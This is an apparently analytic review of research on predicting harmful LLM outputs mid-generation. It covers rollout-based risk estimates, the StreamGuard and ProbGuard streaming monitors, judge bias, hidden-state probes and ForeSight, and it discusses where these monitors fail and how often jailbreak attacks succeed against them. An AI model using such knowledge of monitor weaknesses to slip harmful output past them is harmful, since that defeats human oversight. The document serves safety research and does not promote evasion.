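In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) offer a general explanation that treats a model's possible responses as a mixture of groups, such as safe and harmful ones. Early on, the text may fit both groups equally well. The outcome is settled during a short stretch they call a critical window, when the groups begin to differ.

Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the change at each token:

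R_k+1 / (1 − R_k+1) = R_k / (1 − R_k) × P(token | prefix, harmful ending) / P(token | prefix, harmless ending)

The last fraction compares how often the token comes next in responses that end up harmful and in those that don't. Mathematically, the risk can jump at a single token or rise gradually. If it starts at 2%, one token that is 200 times as common in responses that end up harmful raises it to 80%. Ten tokens that are each 1.5 times as common raise it step by step to 54%.

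Li and colleagues apply their theory to harmful requests by assuming that safe responses always open with some form of refusal. The critical window then falls on the first few tokens, in line with the work on shallow safety alignment. They also argue that training on corrections helps because it lets a response that begins harmfully end safely. This part of the paper is theoretical, and they did not measure risk curves for harmful responses.

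They ran experiments on maths and reasoning questions with three small open models. They cut each response short at a series of points, resampled the rest 100 times from each cut, and measured how often the model reached its original answer. On a set of competition maths problems, that rate rose by more than 50 percentage points between two neighbouring cuts in 42% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30% from Phi-3-7B and 17% from Qwen-2.5-7B.

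These figures support sudden change, but the responses were cut at fractions of their length, so one jump could cover many tokens. Responses with jumps were also correct less often, by as much as 73 percentage points on one test. Question difficulty may explain part of this gap, because jumps can appear only where the model was unsure. A model that is 90% likely to give the same answer from the start has no room for a 50-point rise.

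### What researchers have measured for harmful text

No published study appears to have traced the risk that a response will become harmful by having the model that wrote it generate continuations from every token. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes how to do this for a toxic joke, by resampling from each prefix and finding where average toxicity jumps, such as from 0.1 to 0.7 in its hypothetical example. The closest experiment is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety classifiers. Its developers generated continuations from every prefix to label the token at which a response becomes unsafe. They used a collection of other models for this, so the results don't give the risk under the model that wrote the response.

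Scores from existing monitors are weak evidence of whether the risk rises gradually or jumps. *TRACE* learns from labels on finished responses, which don't show where the harm began, and the paper warns that crossing the monitor's threshold does not locate that point. *ADTGuard* (2026) estimates where the harm begins from rises in the monitor's own risk curve during the previous round of training. A sharp rise in a monitor's score could therefore come from the training method or from the text.

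Park, Park and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, followed a simpler signal in responses to harmful requests. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The researchers made one list of words and phrases typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and another typical of refusal, such as "I cannot" and "Sorry". At each position t, they averaged the ten highest scores from each list and took the difference:

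S_t = average compliance score − average refusal score

A positive value means that compliance words score higher. The researchers tested four open models with three methods of tricking a model into answering. They used 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and method, which produced 720 responses. A safety classifier labeled 39.6% of these responses harmful.

The average of S_t over the first five tokens separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.78 for the position at which refusal words first took the lead and 0.68 for the score before the first token.

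The early signal is modest, since a simple search for refusal keywords reached 0.75. Some of the separation reflects differences between the models and attacks. When the researchers calculated the AUC within each of the 12 model-attack combinations and averaged the results, the first two figures fell to 0.72 and 0.68. For one attack on Qwen, both were close to chance.

The models in this experiment used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so no choice was random. The experiment therefore measures how early the ending can be predicted from the word scores, but it can't show where a random choice between tokens would have decided the ending.

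Park and colleagues also tried a rule that stopped a response and substituted a standard refusal if refusal words first took the lead after the fifth token. The share of harmful responses fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect varied widely. The share dropped from 80% to zero for one attack on Mistral, but it did not change in any of the four models for the attack that spreads over several turns of conversation.

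The rule never stopped an ordinary harmless request, but it stopped 46% of harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks, so the format itself was partly triggering it. An extra condition on the score before the first token reduced this to 12.6%. The method also depends on English word lists and needs the scores of all the listed tokens, so a list of the 20 most likely tokens at each position is not enough.

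A safety signal can change suddenly without a change in risk. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked an internal signal associated with refusal in reasoning models. In one model, the signal dropped noticeably around the first generated token even when the request was harmless.

The opening also doesn't always determine the outcome, so a strong early sign of refusal can be misleading. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a model after further training on harmful examples. For 68 requests, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9, but 52 of them still led to harmful text. Such training is meant to damage a model's safety, so this proportion is weak evidence about ordinary models.

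### What a fork means for a forecast

Suppose the next token has a 30% chance of making harm certain and a 70% chance of ruling it out. Before the model samples that token, the risk is 30%, and even a larger monitor can't make a better forecast from the same prefix. After the model samples it, a perfect monitor could predict the outcome with certainty.

A real monitor may also output 30% because it can't distinguish two kinds of prefix, for instance when half of them have a risk of zero and half a risk of 60%. In that case, a closer reading of the prefix could improve the estimate. Sampling many continuations from one prefix would show whether this is happening. If about 30% of them end up harmful, the uncertainty comes from tokens not yet sampled, but if 60% or none do, the prefix contains information about the risk that the monitor didn't use.

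Before a fork, an operator can stop the response or wait for the next token, and either choice can be a mistake. Stopping every response with a 30% risk interrupts seven harmless responses for every three harmful ones. Waiting avoids these interruptions, and it does no harm if the fork comes before any harmful content, as with a choice between "Sure" and "I cannot". But if the forking token completes the harmful content, as the digit did in the physics question, stopping after it is too late to prevent the harm.

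## How is the risk of an unfinished response estimated by sampling its continuations?

The most direct way to estimate future risk is to have the model finish the same response many times and count how many of the endings are harmful. Each sampled ending is a rollout. For a single prefix, the procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the prompt and the response so far unchanged, and let the model write N rollouts at the chosen temperature and length limit.
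2. Have the judge read each complete response, including the prefix, and label it 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.
3. Average the N labels.

The result is an unbiased estimate of R_k for that model, judge and settings, but it can be far off and takes much longer to produce than the next token. Two monitoring systems from 2026, StreamGuard and ProbGuard, therefore use rollouts only to train a second model to predict the share that are harmful.

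### How far off is a sampled share?

If the true risk is R, the standard error of the share from N independent rollouts is

√(R(1 − R)/N)

Both systems use 16 rollouts per prefix. The table shows the resulting error at different levels of risk, and how many rollouts would reduce the error to a fifth of the risk.

| True risk | Standard error with 16 rollouts | Chance that all 16 are harmless | Rollouts needed for an error of one-fifth of the risk |
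|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | almost 0 | 25 |
| 10% | 7.5 points | 19% | 225 |
| 1% | 2.5 points | 85% | about 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 points | 98% | about 25,000 |

With 16 rollouts, the estimate can only be a multiple of 6.25%, so a prefix with a 1% risk gets an estimate of either zero or at least six times the true value. If all 16 rollouts are harmless, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 17%. The method works much better for prefixes that are already dangerous than for the low-risk openings where a cascade starts.

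Fewer samples are enough to find which outcome is more common. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four small models, using several temperatures. The label a judge gave (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single response agreed with the verdict of the larger sample 90.3% of the time, and three responses agreed about 95% of the time. But requests with risks of 5% and 30% both usually lead to harmless responses, so three samples may identify the usual outcome without measuring the risk.

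Huang and colleagues, who developed ProbGuard, found the same difference when they compared small samples with a reference of 128 rollouts per prefix. With 16 rollouts, only 3.6% of prefixes fell on the other side of the threshold between safe and unsafe from the reference, but the two estimates typically differed by 7.1 percentage points. The gap was 10.1 points with 8 rollouts and 4.6 points with 32. The gaps shrink as expected if the small samples were part of the 128 and R(1 − R) averaged about 0.09 across the prefixes. In that case, the typical error of a 16-rollout estimate relative to the true risk would be about 7.5 points.

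### From rollouts to a live monitor

Kavumba and colleagues, who developed StreamGuard, timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 9.8 milliseconds per token on a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, a 300-token response takes about three seconds. Sampling 16 rollouts of 512 tokens each takes about five seconds, even if they run in parallel without slowing each other down. Repeating this after every token of the response would take about 25 minutes and generate up to 2.5 million tokens.

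The compute-heavy sampling happens once, before deployment, and the trained predictor then needs only one pass through the text. The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard takes 9.5 milliseconds per decision and the 1-billion-parameter version takes 3.2 milliseconds, so both can keep pace with the Llama model on average.

The predictor learns from soft targets, which are shares such as 5/16 rather than labels of 0 or 1. If v is the sampled share and f is the prediction, both systems minimise the cross-entropy

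−v log f − (1 − v) log(1 − f)

For one prefix, the loss is smallest when f = v. For a group of prefixes that the predictor can't tell apart, it is smallest when f equals the group's average share. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 similar prefixes, each with a risk of 1%. About 850 will have a target of zero and the rest at least 6.25%, but the average will be close to 1%. A predictor can therefore be more accurate than the individual estimates it learned from if it has seen enough similar prefixes.

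Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, object to this kind of training because it treats a noisy share as if it were the true probability. They study maths problems, where rollouts from a partial solution show how often it leads to the right answer, and they also use 16 rollouts per prefix. The objection is only partly right. If K of N rollouts have the outcome in question, multiplying the loss above by N gives

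−K log f − (N − K) log(1 − f)

This is the standard loss for fitting a probability to a count, so training pushes the prediction toward the right number. But a single number can't show how reliable the prediction is.

Li and colleagues' predictor outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ, which define a Beta distribution over plausible probabilities with a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). A mean of 30% has a standard deviation of 4.6 points if κ is 99 and 26 points if κ is 2. When they used both outputs to choose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher on average than with standard training. StreamGuard and ProbGuard output only one number, but a harm monitor with a second output like κ might be able to distinguish a prefix that really has a 30% risk from one it can't assess.

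### StreamGuard

StreamGuard predicts the broader version of future risk that Kavumba and colleagues use:

V(x, y_1 … y_t) = E[O(x, complete response)]

where O is the judge's score and a chosen mixture of models writes the continuations. To estimate it, they had four models (Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion) each write four rollouts at temperature 0.7. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored the results, and the average of the 16 scores became the target. The last token of each response was an exception. There, the target was the label that the response already had in its dataset.

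The researchers generated rollouts only for unsafe prompts because, in their datasets, only those had unsafe responses. Responses to harmless prompts presumably got a target of zero throughout. StreamGuard therefore had no training examples of a harmless request that gradually leads to harm, although a forecast would be valuable in such cases.

The main comparison is with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a boundary detector. The test contains 813 harmful responses, each with a marked sentence where the harm begins. An alarm goes off after two unsafe predictions in a row and counts as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence. The last column of the table gives the false-alarm rate on XSTest-Resp, which includes harmless responses worded similarly to unsafe requests. The lower four rows are versions of StreamGuard trained with different targets.

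| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of 16 rollouts | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest rollout score instead of the average | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest rollout score instead of the average | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Rollouts from Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
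| Rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

StreamGuard stopped about 22 more of the 813 responses on time and missed about 24 fewer. At this size, it did so without extra false alarms. But the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard had a false-alarm rate of 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, so its small advantage in timing (92.4% against 91.0%) may partly come from flagging responses more readily.

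An alarm counts as "on time" if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, so some harmful words may already have appeared. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one. The figures therefore show that the method intervenes quickly, but they are weak evidence that it can predict harm before it appears.

They also don't establish that forecasting is a better training target than boundary detection. The two systems were trained on different data as well as different targets, and Kavumba and colleagues did not train a version of StreamGuard on boundary labels for the same responses. Differences between the underlying models are a less likely explanation for StreamGuard's better results. A 0.6-billion-parameter StreamGuard built on Qwen3 was on time for 92.3% of the responses, compared with 88.3% for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size, with nearly equal false-alarm rates.

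Using the highest of the 16 scores as the target makes the monitor more sensitive, but its output no longer estimates risk. If each rollout has a 10% chance of being harmful, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 is, so the target will usually be high. Using the lowest score has the opposite problem, because a single harmless rollout makes the target low.

The number of prefixes with targets mattered much less. When the researchers supplied a target for the first token and then only for every eighth token, StreamGuard was on time for 93.1% of the responses, with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. Developers can therefore skip much of the sampling without an obvious loss on these tests.

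### Whose future does StreamGuard predict?

The choice of models used to write the continuations had a large effect. StreamGuard intervened on time much more often when trained only on Llama's continuations than when trained only on Qwen's.

Sampling from a mixture of models doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose that, after the same prefix, one model has a 5% risk and another has a 65% risk. An equal mixture gives a target of 35%, which is wrong for both. StreamGuard takes only the text as input, so it cannot directly identify which model is writing.

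Kavumba and colleagues use the mixture to avoid copying the habits of any single model. The mixture also lets a company attach StreamGuard to a model whose probabilities and internal states the company can't see. The researchers report only how well StreamGuard classifies responses and when it intervenes. They don't compare its scores with the sampled risk of a monitored model, so a score of 0.3 may be a useful warning without meaning that 30% of that model's continuations would be harmful.

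### ProbGuard

ProbGuard is designed to estimate the monitored model's own risk. Huang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations of each prefix from the model that wrote it, at temperature 1 and up to 512 tokens each, and labeled them with CalibEval, a judge built for the purpose. The predictor is a Qwen3 model with at most 8 billion parameters.

It reads the prompt, but in place of the response's text it receives the probabilities that the monitored model computed at each step:

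1. The software takes the 50 most likely next tokens and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
2. It converts each candidate into text and divides that text into ProbGuard's own tokens, since different models split words differently.
3. It looks up the vectors that represent these tokens inside ProbGuard and averages them, so that each candidate has one vector.
4. It adds up the 50 vectors, weighting each by its probability.

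If p_ij is the rescaled probability of candidate j at step i and e_ij is its vector, the input for that step is

z_i = Σ p_ij × e_ij

After ten steps, ProbGuard has ten such vectors. They can show, for example, that the model almost refused before it began to comply, which the chosen tokens alone would not reveal. The operator needs access to 50 token probabilities per step but not to the model's weights or hidden states.

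ProbGuard's input, as Huang and colleagues describe it, has a drawback at forking tokens because the vectors don't show which candidate the software picked. ProbGuard can detect earlier picks indirectly, through their effect on later probabilities, but it can't yet detect the latest one. If the tenth token decides between a refusal and an answer, ProbGuard would need the eleventh set of probabilities to detect which was chosen.

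The researchers tested ProbGuard on three models, with 1,000 prompts from each of three safety datasets. The table shows Brier scores after ten tokens on one of them, PKU-SafeRLHF. The scores measure error against the share of harmful rollouts, so lower is better.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its own risk in words | 0.152 | 0.236 | 0.038 |
| Model's probability of answering "true" | 0.256 | 0.312 | 0.263 |
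| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.115 | 0.192 | 0.010 |
| ProbGuard's training with tokens as input | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| ProbGuard-8B | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.004 |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, ProbGuard's average Brier score was 0.029, while the next best method, Qwen3Guard-Stream, averaged 0.142. ProbGuard also had a lower expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into ten ranges and averaging the gap between the mean prediction and the mean target in each. On PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3-8B, this error was 0.025 for ProbGuard and 0.098 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Calibration error alone isn't enough to judge a forecaster, because one that assigned every prefix the overall average risk would have zero calibration error.

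Asking a model to estimate its own risk worked badly. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, because the targets lie between 0 and 1. The method based on the probability of "true" scored worse than 0.25 in seven of the nine tests. Risks stated in words scored worse than 0.25 in two, with Brier scores from 0.038 to 0.373. The models tested had 8 or 9 billion parameters and no special training for the question, so these results don't rule out useful self-reports from larger or specially trained models.

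### What the Brier scores measure

Because ProbGuard's target is a sampled share, its Brier score combines the error in the prediction with the noise in the target:

average of (f − share)² = average of (f − R)² + average of R(1 − R)/16

For Qwen3-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the score is 0.0141. The comparison of sampling budgets, which used the same model, dataset and prefix length, suggests that R(1 − R) averages about 0.09, so the noise term is about 0.0056. The remaining 0.0085 or so is the squared error of the prediction itself, which corresponds to a typical error of about 9 percentage points. Sampling 16 rollouts directly has a similar error, 7.5 points, but takes far more compute.

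If the forecasts were scored against the actual outcome of a single response, the expected Brier score would be about 0.0085 + 0.09, or roughly 0.1, which is seven times the published figure. Even a perfect forecast would score about 0.09, because much about the ending was still undecided after ten tokens.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven because only ProbGuard was trained on these targets. A boundary detector that gives a low score after ten harmless tokens may be doing its own task correctly, but its Brier score will be poor if most of the rollouts turn harmful. The table also has no baseline that always predicts the average risk, so it doesn't show how much of each score comes from knowing that average. This matters most for Gemma, where Qwen3Guard-Stream also scored very well. That may be because Gemma rarely gave harmful responses, so any monitor that nearly always predicts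 safety would score well.

The token-based version of ProbGuard is a fairer comparison because it trained on the same targets. For Qwen3-8B, it achieves about 98% of ProbGuard's improvement over Qwen3Guard-Stream, so most of the gain comes from training on sampled shares, and the probabilities add a little more. The probabilities helped more for Llama, perhaps because the training for this comparison used only Qwen3-8B. The same words can be riskier or safer when a different model continues them, and the probabilities may help ProbGuard detect this.

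### Stopping attacks and interrupting harmless responses

Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop responses after ten tokens. They tested six methods of tricking Qwen3-8B into answering harmful requests, using 100 requests from each of two test collections, and had GPT-5 judge the results. Without a monitor, an average of 53.8% of attacks succeeded on the first collection and 37.8% on the second. With ProbGuard, the rates fell to 0.8% and 0.7%, or nine successes in 1,200 attempts. With Llama Guard 3, an existing safety classifier, the rates were 3.7% and 1.2%.

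These low rates alone don't show that ProbGuard is usable, since a monitor that stopped every response would reduce them to zero. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to maximize the F1 score on separate PKU-SafeRLHF data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful responses that trigger one, and the best threshold depends on how common harmful responses are. The main ProbGuard paper reports no false-alarm rate on harmless requests. Measuring that rate is especially important because ProbGuard's 3,000 training prompts were all harmful.

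ProbGuard also reads the prompt, so some of its success may come from recognising dangerous requests. Its Brier score improved only slightly as it saw more of the response, from 0.0174 after five tokens to 0.0157 after twenty. Testing a version without access to the prompt would help show how much the first tokens contribute.

StreamGuard's 4.5% on XSTest-Resp is better evidence about false alarms, but that set is deliberately difficult, so the figure doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt everyday conversations.

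### How the judge changes the risk

More rollouts reduce sampling error but can't correct a judge that makes systematic mistakes. If the judge flags a share a of harmless responses and misses a share b of harmful ones, the expected estimate for a prefix with risk R is

R(1 − b) + (1 − R)a

In the comparison of judges described earlier, which used responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, CalibEval wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless responses (a) and missed about 6% of the harmful ones (b). If it had the same error rates on rollouts, it would estimate a risk of 50% correctly but a risk of 1% as 6.7%. Someone who knew a and b could recover the true risk by subtracting a from the estimate and dividing by 1 − a − b, but even small errors in a would be large relative to a risk of 1%.

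The same formula gives very different results for GPT-5, which agreed with 79% of the dataset's labels, compared with 94% for CalibEval. GPT-5 flagged 99.6% of the responses labelled harmful, so almost all its disagreements came from flagging responses labelled harmless. This pattern fits a stricter policy better than random mistakes, which would probably go in both directions.

According to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), GPT-4 recommended labels for the dataset and human annotators revised them using a detailed handbook. CalibEval's high agreement with these labels may mean that it has learned this labeling policy, especially if its training included labels from the same collection. The attack results don't depend on CalibEval in the same way, because GPT-5, the stricter judge, decided which attacks had succeeded.

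Two judges can also follow their instructions correctly and still disagree. The judge in *CourtGuard* (2026) rates a response partly by how much effort it would save someone who wanted to cause harm. On this measure, a saving of less than 30% counts as a low threat and more than 60% as a high one. A judge instructed to flag any help with a harmful request would flag many responses that this one rates as minor.

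StreamGuard has similar problems because its targets come from Qwen3Guard, which labels some texts "controversial" when their harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy in force. Qwen3Guard's strict setting counts these texts as unsafe, and its loose setting counts them as safe. Neither setting is always better on the ordinary safety tests reported in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. On prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of user messages, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 82.8 with the loose setting and 68.9 with the strict one. On responses from SafeRLHF, it has 64.2 with the loose setting and 70.5 with the strict one. StreamGuard learned from the strict setting, so its risk estimates reflect that policy. Its main competitor belongs to the same family of classifiers that produced its targets, so the two systems are not fully independent.

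Human labels don't provide a fixed standard either. Both StreamGuard and ProbGuard use data from WildGuard, a public collection of safety data. When people relabelled WildGuard prompts for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of them switched between safe and unsafe. The relabelling covered prompts, not responses, but it shows how much labels can depend on the annotators and their instructions.

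A judge's labels can change with the wording of its instructions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one small Llama model judged about 2.46 million outputs with three versions of its instructions and gave the same label all three times for 75.1% of them. Agreement would probably be higher for a simple choice between harmful and harmless, because this judge had to choose among several kinds of behaviour and was not given the original request. Larsen found that two different judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labelled. He also traced at least 9 of the 81 label changes in one model's greedy responses to the judge alone.

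A judge's errors also vary by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models recognise explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Using the same pair of error rates to correct the estimates for every subject could therefore make those for violence more accurate and those for financial advice less accurate.

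## Do a model's internal states reveal the outcome before the text does?

StreamGuard and ProbGuard, the two monitors trained on sampled continuations, work from a model's text or its token probabilities. These are the outputs of a much larger computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, every token passes through 32 layers, and each layer produces a hidden state of thousands of numbers. Researchers have searched these hidden states for signs of how a response will end, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the response from them.

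Strictly speaking, hidden states contain no information beyond what is in the prefix, because the model computes them from the prefix. Even a perfect probe could therefore only output the future risk, which is R_0 for the prompt alone and R_1 after one token. Hidden states may still make that information easier to use, because they already encode much about the request and the model's likely reply, which a separate classifier has to infer from the text.

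### Features of a response before it begins

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states at the end of a prompt to predict six features of the coming response. Two were its length and number of reasoning steps, and two were choices the model would make later, such as which animal to put in a story. The other two were whether an answer would be correct and whether the model's verdict on a factual statement would match the truth.

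The main tests covered base and tuned versions of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the tuned models, the predicted lengths and step counts closely followed the real ones, and predictions of the other four features beat random guessing. Probes trained on one collection of prompts also worked on another collection for the same task, though less accurately. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were far less accurate than the probes.

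Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but a probe could succeed even if the model had nothing like a plan. For example, a person could predict from a request for a detailed essay that the reply will probably be long. The responses also came from greedy decoding, so random sampling did not make them harder to predict. The researchers leave open whether the model uses the information that their probes found. The six features they studied do not include whether a response is harmful.

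For the animal in the story and the correctness of an answer, prediction accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model attends more to local wording in the middle. Alternatively, the probes may have been poorly suited to the hidden states of later tokens because they were trained on prompts.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with text more directly, though again for correctness rather than harm. The comparison used 412 answers that had not stated a conclusion after 48 tokens. Of these answers, 45 turned out wrong. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier based on the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641. With so few wrong answers, the true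 gap could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.21. A stronger text classifier, such as a language model trained for the task, might also narrow the gap.

### Predicting refusals from the prompt alone

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used a linear probe to predict what Llama-3.1-8B would eventually do. The probe adds up the numbers in the model's 18th-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using learned weights. They first used it to save computation on 27 text-classification datasets, skipping the model's written explanation whenever the probe was confident of the final answer. This cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

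Some prompts don't contain enough information for a reliable prediction, so the system needs a rule for when to abstain. Ashok and May take theirs from conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's scores into predictions with a known error limit. In its standard form, with two possible outcomes such as "refuses" and "complies", it works like this:

1. Set aside n validation prompts that the probe did not train on, run the model on them and record each outcome.
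2. Give each prompt a score of 1 minus the probability that the probe assigned to the actual outcome. A high score means that the probe was badly wrong.
3. Choose an error limit α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 prompts and a limit of 10%, this is the 90th score.
4. For a new prompt, compute the score that each possible outcome would have, and keep the outcomes at or below the cut-off. If exactly one remains, predict it. If both or neither remain, abstain and let the model write its response.

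The kept outcomes include the actual one with a probability of at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and 99 validation prompts, the new prompt's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument requires the new prompt to come from the same source as the validation prompts, so it doesn't hold when attackers search for unusual prompts.

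The limit also covers all prompts together, including those on which the system abstains. If the system makes a prediction for only 15% of prompts, a 10% limit would still allow two-thirds of those predictions to be wrong.

In their experiments, Ashok and May instead used the lowest confidence level at which the probe was right on at least 90% of the validation prompts that reached it. This rule targets the accuracy of the predictions the system actually makes, but it doesn't come with the conformal guarantee. If 100 validation prompts reach the level, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, and choosing the lowest level that passes favours levels whose measured accuracy is high by chance. When the probe had to predict whether the model would follow a required data format, accuracy on new prompts fell as low as 84%.

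The test most closely related to harm used malicious and benign requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Ashok and May told the model to refuse malicious requests, and the probe predicted whether it would. The probe was confident on 83% of the requests and right on more than 90% of those. On two collections that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, it was confident on only 15% and 44%. The WildJailbreak result may be only weak evidence that internal states reveal the outcome in advance, because a probe that merely recognised malicious requests would also have done well.

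The abstract of a later version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on such probes reduced successful jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests) by 91%. As with ProbGuard's results against attacks, that figure means little unless we also know what share of harmless requests the system blocks.

Ashok and May found, however, that their probes were not much better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They suggest that a probe can't find information the model lacks. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2025) reports more success at predicting correctness from the question alone. Its probes were trained on trivia questions and also worked on other tests of knowledge. According to the abstract, they predicted correctness better than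 both the models' stated confidence and predictors without access to hidden states, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes may therefore be able to predict a model's errors on some kinds of question but not others.

### ForeSight: one token into the response

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, predict harm from the hidden states just after the model's first token. At that point the model may have written only "I" or "Sure", but the hidden states also reflect the whole request. The raw vectors from all layers contain about 100,000 numbers, many of them irrelevant or redundant. ForeSight reduces them in four steps:

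1. Sparse selection. For each layer, a linear classifier learns to separate harmful from harmless responses, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. ForeSight keeps the numbers with the largest weights, up to 35% of the total weight.
2. Clustering. It groups the remaining numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples, and replaces each group with its average. A layer ends up with at most 20 values.
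3. Layer weighting. It multiplies each layer's values by a weight that depends on how well that layer's classifier did on validation data, and joins the results.
4. Prediction. A small neural network turns the joined values into a probability of harm, and 50% or more counts as a warning.

The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on prompts from five safety collections. Three language models judged each complete response, and the main data kept only the responses on which all three agreed. This removed about a quarter of Llama's responses and an eighth of Qwen's, presumably the hardest to classify.

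ForeSight's F1 scores ranged from 64 to 79 with Llama and from 72 to 83 with Qwen, and were the highest in nine of ten comparisons. On HarmEval with Llama, the F1 score was 73.5 with all the numbers and 78.5 after selection and clustering. Accuracy rose from 74.42% to 79.07%, which is only four more correct predictions out of 86 (68 instead of 64). The table for this comparison has the F1 and accuracy headings swapped.

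### How many harmful responses did ForeSight catch?

The scores for Qwen3-8B look better than those for Llama, but they depend on very few harmful responses. The figures fit an F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. For either class,

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors)

where "correct" is the number of responses rightly assigned to that class and "errors" is the number of mistakes of both kinds.

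For HarmEval, the appendix lists 458 responses from Qwen that all three judges called harmless and 9 that all three called harmful, 467 in total. ForeSight's accuracy of 98.94% is 93 out of 94, and 94 is about a fifth of 467, although the paper states that the test sets contain a tenth of the data. RoBERTa, a text classifier that the researchers trained for comparison, has the same accuracy but an F1 of only 49.73. That is the score for flagging nothing when one response is harmful:

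- harmless class: 2 × 93 / (2 × 93 + 1) = 99.47%
- harmful class: 0%
- average: 49.73%

ForeSight's F1 of 83.06 fits one harmful response caught and one false alarm:

- harmless class: 2 × 92 / (2 × 92 + 1) = 99.46%
- harmful class: 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 1) = 66.67%
- average: 83.06%

If ForeSight had missed that one response, its F1 would have dropped to about 49.5.

For CatQA, the appendix lists 504 harmless and 9 harmful responses. ForeSight's accuracy of 98.06% matches 101 correct out of 103, and 103 is again about a fifth of the total. RoBERTa's 97.09% matches 100 out of 103, so the test set had three harmful responses if RoBERTa again flagged nothing. Its F1 should then be 49.26, and the published 49.36 may be a misprint. ForeSight's F1 of 74.50 fits one harmful response caught, two missed and no false alarms, because the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes would be 50% and 99.01%,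 which average 74.50%. Each collection has nine harmful responses, so a fifth of the data would contain about two, and test sets with one and three are plausible.

The same calculation gives counts for the other three collections, assuming that the weakest comparison classifier flagged nothing.

| Collection (Qwen3-8B) | Test responses | Harmful | Caught by ForeSight | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
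| HarmEval | 94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CatQA | 103 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| S-Eval | 177 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| ToxicChat | 94 | 18 | 13 | 6 |
| WildJailbreak | 109 | 21 | 12 | 10 |

Altogether, ForeSight caught 33 of 59 harmful responses and raised 20 false alarms on 518 harmless ones. The signal is real but much weaker than F1 scores above 80 suggest. In the table's ToxicChat row, 19% of responses are harmful, which doesn't match the appendix, where only 42 of 616 unanimous responses (7%) are.

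Some of the published margins also compare two kinds of F1 score. Latent Guard, another method based on hidden states, has an F1 of 50 on HarmEval with Qwen. Its figures fit an F1 for the harmful class alone, with the only harmful response caught and two false alarms. Averaged over both classes, its F1 would be 74.5, so ForeSight's whole advantage there is one fewer false alarm. Using the average for both methods would also reverse ForeSight's only loss on F1, which was to Latent Guard on CatQA with Llama.

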